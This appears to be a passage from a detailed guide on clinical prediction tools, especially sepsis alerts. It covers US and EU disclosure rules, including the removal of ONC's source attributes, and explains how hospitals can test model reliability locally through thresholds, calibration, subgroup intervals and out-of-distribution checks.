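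Vendors had until 31 December 2024 to comply with the rule, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). The attributes to be disclosed for a predictive tool included its output, its intended and out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of its training and test data. They also included its known risks, validation, performance, and the plan for maintaining and monitoring it. Vendors also had to manage the risks of the predictive tools they supplied.

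The descriptions had to be in plain language, but they did not have to be on the clinician's main screen. A vendor could display them directly, let the user drill down to them, or link to them from the software, so it could comply while keeping the limits of its sepsis score several clicks away from the score. That would be tolerable for a committee with plenty of time, but a nurse with a deteriorating patient would probably never see them.

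### Why ONC removed them

ONC proposed to drop the attributes in December 2025, less than a year after they had become available. Its proposal in the Federal Register gives several reasons:

- Vendors had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or the technical background to use the information during care.
- ONC had no publicly available evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened, recorded or modified a single attribute. Nor had it any that the requirement had led a hospital to remove a deficient algorithm or test one on local data.
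- The expected savings had not appeared. In 2024 ONC had estimated that better-informed hospitals would choose more sensitive sepsis models, saving up to $3 billion over ten years.
- The requirement applied to vendors of certified software but not to other companies selling similar AI, and ONC lacked the authority to treat them all alike.
- Vendors found the requirement costly and said that it held back innovation, and an executive order of January 2025 had called for the removal of barriers to AI.

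The claim about missing evidence is weaker than it sounds, because hospitals use these attributes inside their own software and no public count would exist unless a vendor or hospital released one. The report that clinicians lacked time came from a letter by the EHR Association, the trade association for the vendors who had to pay for compliance. The report is still plausible, since most of the people interviewed for the Michigan label also lacked time for statistics.

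The comments that hospital governance, procurement and safety teams are the main readers of model cards partly answer ONC. The LTPAC HIT Collaborative (2026), which speaks for health technology in long-term care, asked ONC to keep the cards for governing algorithms and for safety. ONC's statement already covered administrators as well as doctors and nurses. But a committee may read a card once, before approving a purchase, from a copy the vendor emailed. That reading would not appear in the record software's usage data.

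The California Department of Justice (2026) also objected, in a letter from Attorney General Rob Bonta. In August 2022, Bonta had begun an inquiry into how California's hospitals deal with racial and ethnic disparities in the decision tools they buy. Many of the hospitals said they relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally lacked insight into the vendor's modelling, and important information was often proprietary. Some had removed race from their data but reported no internal check on whether this affected bias.

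The letter also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies. About 90% of the more than 150 responses rated AI transparency as important. Answers like these show that people want information, but not whether they use it once they have it. The hospital inquiry is similarly limited because it started more than two years before the attributes became available. It is better evidence that hospitals lacked information than that the attributes supplied it.

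California's best argument is that if providers find model cards hard to use, ONC should revise the cards rather than abandon them. In response to the complaint about uneven rules, California similarly argues that ONC should not lower its requirements for certified products to match those for uncertified ones. But the rules were uneven. A hospital that bought a sepsis model from a company outside the certification programme had no right to the 31 attributes. ONC could not create that right, so it had to choose between a requirement that covered part of the market and no requirement at all.

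ONC released the final HTI-5 rule on 26 October 2026. The rule removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, revises 7 and leaves 39 unchanged, whereas the proposal would have removed 34, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. ONC still kept its proposal to remove source attributes, although Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed this. It acknowledged that transparency had value, but cited low use by clinicians, the burden on vendors, and the view that algorithm safety is a matter for FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. On the day of the release, the EHR Association (2026) was still evaluating the rule but said it was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations.

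The removal takes effect on 28 December 2026. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress from its auditing office, the GAO, confirms the date. The removal also ends the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. According to Pennic, certification will no longer include a check on whether vendors monitor their models for drift, a change in performance over time as patients, practice or data change.

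The deleted paragraphs contained both the requirements for predictive models and the older, shorter list for evidence-based tools. A vendor of certified software will no longer have to tell a pharmacist which publication supports a drug-interaction rule. Many vendors will presumably continue to do so, since the change doesn't forbid it and pharmacists will ask. A hospital would still be wise to save, before the requirement ends, the attributes its software displays, as a record of what the vendor said about each tool.

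### The nondiscrimination duty on US hospitals

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits health care providers that receive federal funds from discriminating against patients on grounds such as race, sex, age or disability. A regulation under it requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their patient care decision support tools use inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. They must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

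This duty falls on the hospital, but the vendor knows what the inputs are. HTI-1 had required vendors to disclose whether a tool used specific demographic data, one of the attributes that HIMSS lists as new. With that requirement gone, the hospital still has to find out which inputs a tool uses, even though the vendor no longer has to tell it. The California Department of Justice warned ONC that removing the requirement would make compliance much more difficult. A hospital can ask the vendor for a list of inputs, and should keep the request and the reply, since its compliance depends on the efforts it makes.

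The nondiscrimination rule is a poor substitute for the attributes because it covers little of what they covered. For example, an inventory made for the rule need not mention the sepsis score's first-hour limit, because that limit does not depend on a protected characteristic.

An inventory of inputs can also miss discrimination. California's letter describes a widely used algorithm that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019). The algorithm chose patients for extra care using their health care costs as a measure of medical need. Black patients tended to have lower costs because they had less access to care, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were and left many of them out. The harm came from the cost input, which does not measure race. The general ban on discrimination would still apply to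 such a tool, but the hospital would find the problem only by comparing results between groups of patients.

### What EU law requires

In the EU, decision support often falls under the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021. Software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, predicting or treating disease in individual patients. The regulation has no equivalent of the US exemption for software that lets clinicians review the basis for its recommendations. In a 2017 case brought by the trade body Snitem and Philips France, the EU's Court of Justice held that software can be a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions, contraindications and excessive doses. FDA lists the same function among its examples of software that can be exempt.

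In the EU, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, the second lowest of four main risk classes. The class is higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. From class IIa upwards, an independent body must assess the manufacturer's compliance before the product goes on sale. The instructions for use must state the intended purpose, the patients and users the device is for, its performance characteristics, contraindications and remaining risks. An EU hospital can therefore ask for much of the information about a system's reliability limits under current law.

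The AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems. A medical device that uses AI is high-risk if device law requires it to have an independent assessment, which covers most predictive decision support. The Act divides the duties between the *provider*, usually the developer that puts the system on the market, and the *deployer*, here the hospital.

Article 13 is the main disclosure duty. The provider must design the system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately, and must supply instructions that are concise, complete, correct and clear. This is the 12-section document whose titles Spagnolli and colleagues tested on their survey respondents. Its required contents include:

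- the intended purpose of the system
- the level of accuracy, with the measures used, that the provider has tested and that deployers can expect, together with known and foreseeable circumstances that could change it
- known or foreseeable circumstances, including reasonably foreseeable misuse, that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights
- where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people and specifications for the input data
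- changes to the system that the provider planned in advance
- measures for human oversight, the maintenance the system needs, and how to collect and interpret its logs

For the sepsis score, the circumstances that affect accuracy would have to include the missing blood count, since the developer already knows about it. A provider that disclosed only an overall AUROC would not comply. Like FDA's recommendations, the document does not cover a hospital's own settings, so the stated accuracy may not match that of the system on the ward.

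Article 14 requires the provider to build the system so that people can oversee it effectively. This includes being able to understand its capacities and limitations, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard, override or stop it. The provider can build some oversight measures into the software and leave others for the hospital to carry out.

Under Article 26, the hospital must use the system according to its instructions, monitor how it works, and keep the automatically generated logs it controls for at least six months. Where it controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority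 and support.

Because Article 26 requires the human overseer to have authority, a hospital that obliges a nurse to respond to every alert would have trouble presenting her as the system's overseer. It would have to give her the power to set an alert aside, or name someone else who has it. US certification rules never linked information to authority in this way, even when the 31 attributes were in force.

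Hospitals cannot yet rely on the AI Act's high-risk duties because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Duties for uses the Act lists by purpose, including emergency patient triage, start on 2 December 2027. Duties for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to another part of the Act, where the high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them directly. A hospital should check the status of that proposal before planning around the 2028 date.

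The device and AI rules apply as follows to the three systems described at the start. The results depend on what the manufacturer says the product is for, so they may differ for a real product.

| System | Device in the US? | Device in the EU? | High-risk under the EU AI Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-interaction rule | No, if clinicians can review its basis | Yes, if it uses the patient's own data | No, if people wrote all of its rules |
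| Sepsis score | Probably, because the alert is time-critical | Yes | Yes, from August 2028 as the law stands |
| Language-model assistant | Not if it advises professionals on decisions that aren't urgent and they can check its basis | Yes, if the manufacturer intends it to guide treatment of individual patients | Yes, if it is a device that needs independent assessment |

The assistant is the hardest to classify. FDA expects a recommendation to be based on well-understood and accepted sources, and treats software as a device if nobody can verify that its information comes from such sources. An assistant that bases its answers on the hospital's dosing guideline and shows the passage has a much stronger case for exemption than one that relies on its training alone.

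### Getting the rest by contract

US hospitals will need contracts to get much of what certification used to provide. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 attributes into the purchase agreement and requiring them again with every model update. The update requirement is easy to forget, but a hospital with a full description of the first Epic sepsis model would have learned little from it about the second version, which is a different model.

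The agreement should also specify who monitors performance after launch, since federal certification will no longer require the vendor to do it. HealthLeaders expects liability for harm or discrimination to fall on the organisation that uses an AI system as much as on its developer. If that is right, a hospital that never asked about a tool's limits will struggle to defend itself by saying the vendor didn't disclose them.

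A serious disadvantage of contracts, compared with a general rule, is that they depend on bargaining power. A system of forty hospitals can refuse to sign until the vendor hands over its validation results, but a rural hospital with one part-time informatics nurse probably can't, and may not know what to ask for. HTI-1 gave both the same 31 facts. Small hospitals could partly make up for their weaker position by agreeing on standard terms with other buyers of the same software, or by asking a larger customer to share what it obtained, if that customer's contract doesn't forbid it.

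## Measuring where the system is reliable

Most of what a hospital can get from a vendor describes how the system performed somewhere else, and some of it does not even do that. Stanford HAI's *Flying in the Dark* (2021) describes a review of the documentation for 12 Epic models, in which researchers found that only a third had a test outside the setting that supplied their training data. Before a hospital can disclose a reliability boundary, it usually has to find out where the boundary is:

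1. Decide which patients the system is for and exactly what it should predict.
2. Choose the threshold, and record the reasons.
3. Run the system on the hospital's own patients and compare its output with what happened to them.
4. Check calibration, and check performance in each important group of patients.
5. Find out what happens when inputs are missing or late.
6. Write down what nobody tested.

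The hospital will probably have to revisit the threshold once it has its own results. All of these steps apply to groups of patients, and judging whether a score is reliable for one patient requires other methods.

### Deciding which patients and which outcome

Sepsis has several definitions, and a model's results depend on which one the evaluators use. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second Epic model on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in 2024. They ran it silently, storing the scores without showing them to clinicians. Under Sepsis-3, the definition most common in research, 5,832 of the visits involved sepsis. The number was 3,881 under the US public health agency's surveillance definition and 2,366 under a definition based on Medicare's quality measure.

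At a threshold that balanced sensitivity and specificity, the positive predictive value was 11.4% under Sepsis-3, 6.8% under the Medicare-based definition and 5.9% under the surveillance definition. The AUROC, however, was highest under the Medicare-based definition, at 0.94, so a vendor and a critic could each choose a definition that supported their case.

A definition of sepsis also sets its onset time, which may be later than when a warning would help. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and, on average, would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before Sepsis-3 onset. At Mass General Brigham, the median warning came 3.4 hours before onset. The patients were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a warning can come before the defined onset and still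 come after a doctor would have started treatment.

The choice of patients matters just as much. In the Mass General Brigham study, 68% of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, most of whom are easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. The AUROC was 0.89 across all visits but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. The second figure is the relevant one for a hospital that wants the alert for its wards.

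### Why one accuracy figure is not a boundary

Suppose two hospitals use the same sepsis alert, which has a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%. Sepsis occurs in 7% of admissions at the first hospital and 2% at the second.

| Per 1,000 admissions | 7% have sepsis | 2% have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 70 | 20 |
| True alerts | 23 | 7 |
| Missed cases | 47 | 13 |
| False alerts | 158 | 167 |
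| Positive predictive value | 13% | 4% |
| Accuracy (share of all patients classified correctly) | 80% | 82% |
| Accuracy of a system that never alerts | 93% | 98% |

Accuracy rises slightly in the second hospital even though the alerts there are much less useful, and a system that never alerted would be more accurate in both hospitals. When a condition is rare, other measures can also make a system look better than it is. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) compared the first Epic model with randomly generated alerts. The random alerts had a specificity of 95.5%, and 98% of the patients they left unflagged did not have sepsis. The corresponding figures for the real model were 95.3% and 97.7%.

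The table keeps sensitivity and specificity constant as the share of patients with sepsis changes, but in practice they often change too. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives results by age for the second Epic model at three hospitals around Boston. Positive predictive value was lower in patients over 69 than in those under 34 (13.7% against 22.9%), although sepsis was ten times as common in the older group (7.0% against 0.7%). The arithmetic above would predict a far higher value for the older group. The value was lower because specificity was only 68% in the older patients, compared with 99% in the younger ones. Many older patients have abnormal vital signs for other reasons, which probably explains why so many of them set off false alerts. A hospital can use the arithmetic for a first estimate, but it still needs to test the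 model locally.

### The first Epic model at Michigan

The worked example uses figures from an external validation of the first Epic sepsis model, which Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). NEJM Journal Watch reports 2,552 sepsis cases and nearly 7,000 patients with alerts.

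With the alert threshold set at a score of 6, the model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, or about 1,700 patients, and raised an alert for 18% of everyone in hospital. Patient Safety Solutions gives the specificity as 83%. The positive predictive value was 12%, so staff would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to the first alert for each patient.

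The AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Much of the gap seems to come from how Epic defined sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model built this way learns to predict the cases clinicians recognise, at about the time they recognise them. Singh adds that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients or hospitals.

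Later work found that the first model's performance also varied between hospitals. It was worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

### Counting only the predictions that come in time

A sepsis alert is of little use if the doctor has already ordered antibiotics. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested whether the first Epic model could warn doctors before they suspected sepsis. They used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. They treated the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that doctors suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors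 placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the definition of sepsis.

Kamran and colleagues then took each patient's highest score up to three different cut-off points.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity at 6 | Positive predictive value at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
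| Scores before the first sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

A hospital could truthfully quote any of the three AUROCs. The first is useless for planning care because it includes scores from after sepsis had begun. The last is slightly worse than chance. Kamran and colleagues suspect that the model relied on clinicians' actions, such as antibiotic orders, so a high score often reflected what doctors already thought.

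This is probably only part of the explanation. The performance of a simple comparison model, which used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders, also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Any model has less information to use early in a stay. Doctors also order lactate tests for patients they aren't very worried about, so the last row may exclude some scores that would have helped. Even with generous allowances for these factors, the first model gave Michigan's doctors little early warning.

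Ostermayer and colleagues found similar problems in two Houston emergency departments in 2023, where the median warning time was 0 minutes. Among 7,183 visits with an alert, the positive predictive value was 7.6% when they counted only sepsis that began within six hours after the alert, and 31.4% when they counted sepsis at any point in the visit, including before the alert. Their six-hour sensitivity of 14.7% also makes the alert look better than it was, because it leaves out 1,703 patients who had an alert but whose sepsis did not begin within the six hours after it. When these patients are included, the alert was in time for 10% of sepsis cases.

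Epic replied that organisations using the same model with different workflows had published positive effects on patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. Some evidence supports this. A study by MetroHealth, a Cleveland health system, found that emergency patients whose clinicians had access to the warning system received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital than patients given usual care. A before-and-after study elsewhere found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis, although Dutta and colleagues point out that the study identified cases from billing codes and that staff may have started to record milder cases.

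The accuracy studies and the outcome studies can both be right. A weak alert may still help in a busy emergency department if it prompts a pharmacist to prepare antibiotics quickly. But that benefit also depends on the staff and procedures around the alert, so a hospital that installs only the model may not see the same effect.

### What Epic changed

Epic began developing the second version in February 2021, before the Michigan study appeared. The new version replaced the original formula, a form of logistic regression, with a large set of decision trees, and let each hospital train the model on its own patients. It also adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports. It still uses medication records as an input.

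The new version is clearly better. Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients at four health systems, each time using the threshold that gave 60% sensitivity. The AUROC rose from 0.65–0.84 to 0.82–0.92, and the positive predictive value rose from 7–14% to 13–26%. When they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the new version's AUROC was still 0.80–0.90.

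Dutta and colleagues also conclude that performance held up before treatment. But in their own results, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they excluded scores from after the first lactate order. Precision rose at the same time, which suggests that the mix of patients had changed, so the drop is hard to interpret.

The four health systems were already using the new model when Wong and colleagues tested it. An alert may have prompted a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders count towards the definition of sepsis, so some predictions could have been counted as correct because of the alert itself. The rate of sepsis did not change after the launch, which makes a large effect unlikely. A hospital that isn't yet relying on an alert should test it silently, which avoids this problem.

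The three Boston-area hospitals got good or bad results from the same scores, depending on how the researchers evaluated them. The hospitals used the model without local training and with a threshold of 25. When the researchers gave each stay a single score, as most studies do, the AUROC was 0.86, with 6 false alerts for each true one. The AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one, when they checked at each hour of the stay whether the highest score of the past two hours predicted sepsis in the next eight.

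The usual method overstates the system's performance because it uses information that nobody has at the time. For a patient who develops sepsis, it takes the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores earlier false alarms. Nurses receive those false alarms as well as the ones for other patients. The hourly method also involves arbitrary choices, such as the eight-hour window, and is harder to explain to a committee. A hospital should ask for both sets of figures.

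Wong and colleagues recommend muting repeat alerts, because repeating them every 15 minutes would be intolerable. In the Boston-area data, however, muting alerts for eight hours after each one reduced the hourly AUROC to 0.53, close to chance, probably because an early false alarm silences a later correct alert. This was a simulation at one threshold, so it doesn't show that muting is always a mistake. But the muting rule is an operating parameter, so a test of the system nurses will use has to include it.

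### Choosing a threshold

In the Mass General Brigham study, a threshold of 9 detected 82% of sepsis cases, which equals 24 true alerts and 187 false ones per 1,000 visits. The higher threshold, with 60% sensitivity, would have produced about 18 true alerts and 71 false ones. The lower threshold therefore detects six or seven more patients per 1,000 visits but adds nearly 120 false alerts, or about 18 for each extra patient.

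Whether that is worthwhile depends on what each false alert leads to. If a nurse can deal with one in a minute, 18 may be well worth accepting. If each one leads to blood tests and antibiotics, 18 is probably too many. Dutta and colleagues chose 9 using a common rule that gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight. With about 33 patients without sepsis for every patient with it, using this rule in effect means accepting about 33 false alerts to catch one more case. A committee that adopts 9 should know that it is accepting this tradeoff.

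*Net benefit* is a measure that makes the exchange rate explicit. The committee first decides how many unnecessary reviews it would accept in order to catch one case. If the answer is nine, it thinks a patient is worth reviewing when the risk of sepsis is at least 1 in 10, so *p* is 0.1. For *N* patients, the formula is:

net benefit = (true alerts ÷ *N*) − (false alerts ÷ *N*) × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

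In the worked example with 7% sepsis, the net benefit is 23/1,000 − 158/1,000 × 0.1/0.9, or about 0.005. The alert is worth as much as one that caught 5 cases per 1,000 admissions with no false alarms. That is better than having no alert (zero) and much better than reviewing every patient (about −0.033). At the hospital with 2% sepsis, the same alert has a net benefit of about −0.012, so it would be better to switch it off.

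The formula also shows that when 7% of patients have sepsis, the alert is worth having only in a narrow range, where the hospital would accept between about 7 and 16 unnecessary reviews per case. A hospital that would accept fewer does better without the alert, and one that would accept more does better to review every patient, if it has the staff.

These calculations also count every true alert as useful, even when clinicians already suspected the condition. When Kamran and colleagues counted only scores from before the first sign of that suspicion, the positive predictive value was 5%, or 19 false alerts for each true one. A committee willing to accept at most nine false alerts for each true one should reject that alert.

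Net benefit doesn't account for how many alerts staff can handle in a day. *Performance of machine learning versus the national early warning score* (Watson, Boulitsakis Logothetis and colleagues, 2024) includes a helpful chart that plots the average number of daily alerts against sensitivity. The chart covers models the researchers built to predict death or admission to critical care within 24 hours of arrival at a hospital in Salford, England. They deliberately did not recommend a threshold, because choosing one requires clinical, operational and ethical judgements. A hospital committee can use the chart to make those judgements, and should record who made them.

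### Calibration and missing inputs

An evaluator can check calibration by comparing predictions with outcomes in each band of predicted risk. This check matters most when clinicians see a number that looks like a probability. For example, a score of 60 from the second Epic model does not mean a 60% risk. At Mass General Brigham, no threshold gave a positive predictive value above 50%. A hospital should state that the score is not a probability wherever it appears, or convert it into a tested probability.

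Excluding patients with missing inputs can change the headline figures. Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the definition of sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, so the 60% sensitivity at Michigan applies to only 70% of its sepsis cases. Michigan and Emory could both truthfully report 60% sensitivity, but the alert caught about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory, where the exclusion affected fewer patients.

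Software may also fill in missing data with an assumption. At Mass General Brigham, if the record did not show how a patient was receiving oxygen, the model treated the patient as breathing room air. This is sensible for most patients, but if a nurse has put a patient on oxygen and not yet recorded it, the model will treat a reassuring oxygen level as one the patient reached without extra oxygen.

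A hospital can use stored records to test how missing or late inputs affect the scores, by removing or delaying one input at a time and recalculating. It should also compare real patients whose results came late with those whose results came on time. Deleting values at random will miss part of the problem, because results tend to be late when the laboratory is busy or the patient has just arrived.

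### Small groups blur the boundary

Suppose 40 patients in some group had sepsis and the alert detected 32 of them. The measured sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 65% to 90%. The alert might be missing anywhere from about one case in ten to one in three. With 400 cases and the same measured sensitivity, the interval would be about 76% to 84%.

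Even 40 cases can take a long time to collect. If 7% of admissions involve sepsis and the group makes up 5% of admissions, the hospital needs more than 11,000 admissions to find them.

A statement that performance was "similar" across groups may mean little when one group had few cases. In the Boston-area study, sensitivity was 63% for white patients and 60% for Black patients, which the researchers called similar. But only 77 of the Black patients' stays involved sepsis, so the interval around the 60% runs from roughly 49% to 70%. The data are compatible with no gap and with a gap of more than ten points. A hospital should publish the number of cases beside each percentage and describe a group with very few cases as untested.

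### What an audit takes

*Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) describes this kind of check at Stanford and reports how long it took. The team audited Epic's End-of-Life Index and Stanford's own model, which ran only for patients in hospital. Both predict death within about a year, and the hospital used them or was considering using them to choose patients for conversations about their wishes for care.

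Because waiting to see who died would have taken too long, the team asked clinicians whether they would be surprised if a particular patient died within one year, or within two years in primary care. An answer of "no" counted as a positive case. In the last column, a figure above 1 means the model predicted too few positive cases.

| Setting and model | Patients | Flagged | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Observed ÷ predicted |
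|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care, Epic | 338 | 9% | 37% | 83% | 4.1 |
| Cancer ward, Epic | 150 | 21% | 27% | 88% | 3.0 |
| Cancer ward, Stanford | 114 | 75% | 89% | 82% | 1.7 |
| General hospital medicine, Epic | 305 | 11% | 20% | 76% | 2.5 |
| General hospital medicine, Stanford | 225 | 38% | 69% | 80% | 1.5 |

When either model flagged a patient, clinicians usually agreed. The large difference was in the patients the Epic model did not flag. A hospital that looked only at positive predictive value would have thought the two models were about equally good.

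The calibration figures are less reliable. A doctor may say that a patient's death would not be surprising even when the patient will probably live, and the question used in primary care covered two years, while the model predicted deaths within one year. Both differences would make the model appear to predict too few deaths. The comparison also favours Stanford's model, because clinicians could see its flags when they answered, and one doctor reported occasionally consulting them.

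On the cancer ward, the Epic model flagged only 2 of 22 positive cases among Hispanic or Latino patients whose recorded race was "Other", and none of the 13 cases among men. Lu and colleagues report this as a significant difference from the overall sensitivity of 27%. The 95% confidence interval for 2 out of 22 runs from about 3% to 28%, which includes the overall figure, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. It is still strong enough that a hospital should collect more cases before relying on the model for these patients. For several other groups, Lu and colleagues had fewer than ten patients and called the results inconclusive.

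The audit took an average of 115 person-hours across the three settings, and 8 to 10 months from start to finish. Processing and analysing data took 48 hours, and the clinicians' answers took 9. Lu and colleagues estimate that a repeat would take 75 hours. A large hospital can spare one person for two or three weeks, but Stanford also had researchers who could write the code and a database that already held the patients' details in a standard format. A small hospital might do better to share the work with other hospitals that use the same software, and then check the results on its own patients.

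### A boundary statement

The results should fit on one page. The example below is for the second Epic sepsis model at Michigan and uses the figures from Wong and colleagues. A hospital would replace the comparison threshold of 14 with the one it uses.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| System | Epic sepsis model, version 2, trained further on Michigan's own past patients |
| Tested on | 32,642 visits by adults to one academic hospital, 11 November 2024 to 11 March 2025 |
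| Outcome | Sepsis by the Sepsis-3 definition, identified from the electronic record |
| Threshold | 14, which gives 60% sensitivity |
| Per 1,000 visits with a usable score | 41 patients with sepsis, of whom the alert flags 25 and misses 16; 163 false alerts |
| Warning time | Median 7.3 hours before onset; for a quarter of detected cases, less than 2.7 hours |
| Do not rely on it | In the first hour, unless the blood count is back; 30% of all sepsis cases met the definition in that gap |
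| Meaning of the score | Higher means greater risk, but the number is not a percentage |
| Patient groups | No clear differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity, but too few cases to judge Asian patients (32 with sepsis) or Hispanic patients (45) |
| Weakness of the test | Staff could see the alerts, which may have influenced the orders that define sepsis |
| Not tested | Children; April to October; emergency, ward and intensive care patients separately; sepsis that nobody treated; whether the alert saves lives |
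| Test again | When the version, training, threshold or muting rule changes, and at fixed dates after launch |

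## Recognising a patient for whom the system is unreliable

The boundary statement for Michigan summarises 32,642 visits, but a nurse has to decide about one patient. The test may have included thousands of similar patients, or hardly any with the same combination of illnesses. The overall figures would look the same either way, because a few unusual patients barely affect an average.

A risk estimate can be unreliable even for a common problem. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, built five models to diagnose deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg, from the same six facts about 6,087 patients. Three of the models had an AUROC of 0.84, but they gave one patient risks of 1.1%, 1.2% and 2.8%. Doctors commonly use a threshold of 2%, so the choice of model would have decided whether the patient was flagged.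 The disagreement is partly a calibration problem, since the model that gave 2.8% put all 6,087 patients above 2%. But the other two were well calibrated, and at that threshold one detected 98% of the clots and the other 82%.

Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, recommend that models give a range as well as a single figure. In one of their examples, a tool for brain injuries gives a hypothetical 54-year-old a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with a 95% interval from 48% to 69%. If the interval had run from 8% to 89%, the 59% would have been almost useless. Intervals tend to be widest for patients with rare characteristics, and Riley and colleagues say that a very wide interval may justify not using the model for that patient. However, the interval only reflects how much the estimate would change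 if the developers had drawn a different sample from the same population, so it can be narrow and still wrong for a patient from a different population.

### Checking eligibility and missing data

The simplest check compares the patient with the system's written limits. Software can withhold a sepsis score if the patient is a child, is on a ward where nobody tested the model, or has no blood count in the first hour. Such rules take little work to build and are easy to explain, but they work only when someone has written down the limit and recorded the relevant fact about the patient. If the limits exclude pregnant women but nobody has recorded the pregnancy, the doctor sees a score as usual.

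Missing data cause a similar problem when the software fills the gap with an assumption, as the second Epic model did when nobody had recorded how a patient was receiving oxygen. *Predicting venous thromboembolism among hospitalized adults*, a plan for a real-time model of blood clot risk, replaces a missing measurement with the median of the patients who have one. The planners know this is crude, because doctors order a test more often when they expect an abnormal result, so patients without the test differ from those with it. But more accurate methods would probably need extra models running in the record software. A patient whose blood nobody tested therefore gets a score that assumes a typical result, and the nurse sees an ordinary number with no sign that part of it is a guess.

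In *Addressing the implementation challenge of risk prediction model*, Sun, McCoy and colleagues (2024) propose a better remedy, switching to a smaller version of the model that leaves out the missing factor and corrects the weights of the others. Bakumenko and colleagues similarly advise developers to decide in advance what a system will use when an input is missing, such as measurements alone if the clinical notes are unavailable. The corrected score may still be less reliable, so the display should name the missing input.

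### Detecting unusual inputs

Some patients meet every written rule but are still unlike the people in the training data. A detector of unusual inputs gives each patient a novelty score, which measures how far their data are from the training data. If the score exceeds a chosen cut-off, the software warns the user or withholds its prediction. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) points out that, without this screening, a system for reading retinal photographs may calculate a probability of eye disease from a chest X-ray.

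Detectors of unfamiliar patients are good at catching gross mismatches. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, tested 24 detectors on two intensive care databases, one with 54,826 patients and the other with 18,180. When they treated one database as familiar and the other as foreign, the best detectors separated the two groups almost perfectly, with AUROCs above 0.99. But when they treated patients over 70 as familiar and younger ones as foreign, every detector performed close to chance. Some detectors that rely on the prediction model's confidence did worse than chance on the foreign database, because the model was more confident about the foreign patients than about the familiar ones.

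A hospital can identify a 45-year-old patient with a rule that reads the date of birth, so it doesn't need a detector for that. But a detector that can't separate patients of 45 from patients of 75 is worrying because it will probably also miss moderate differences that nobody has recorded.

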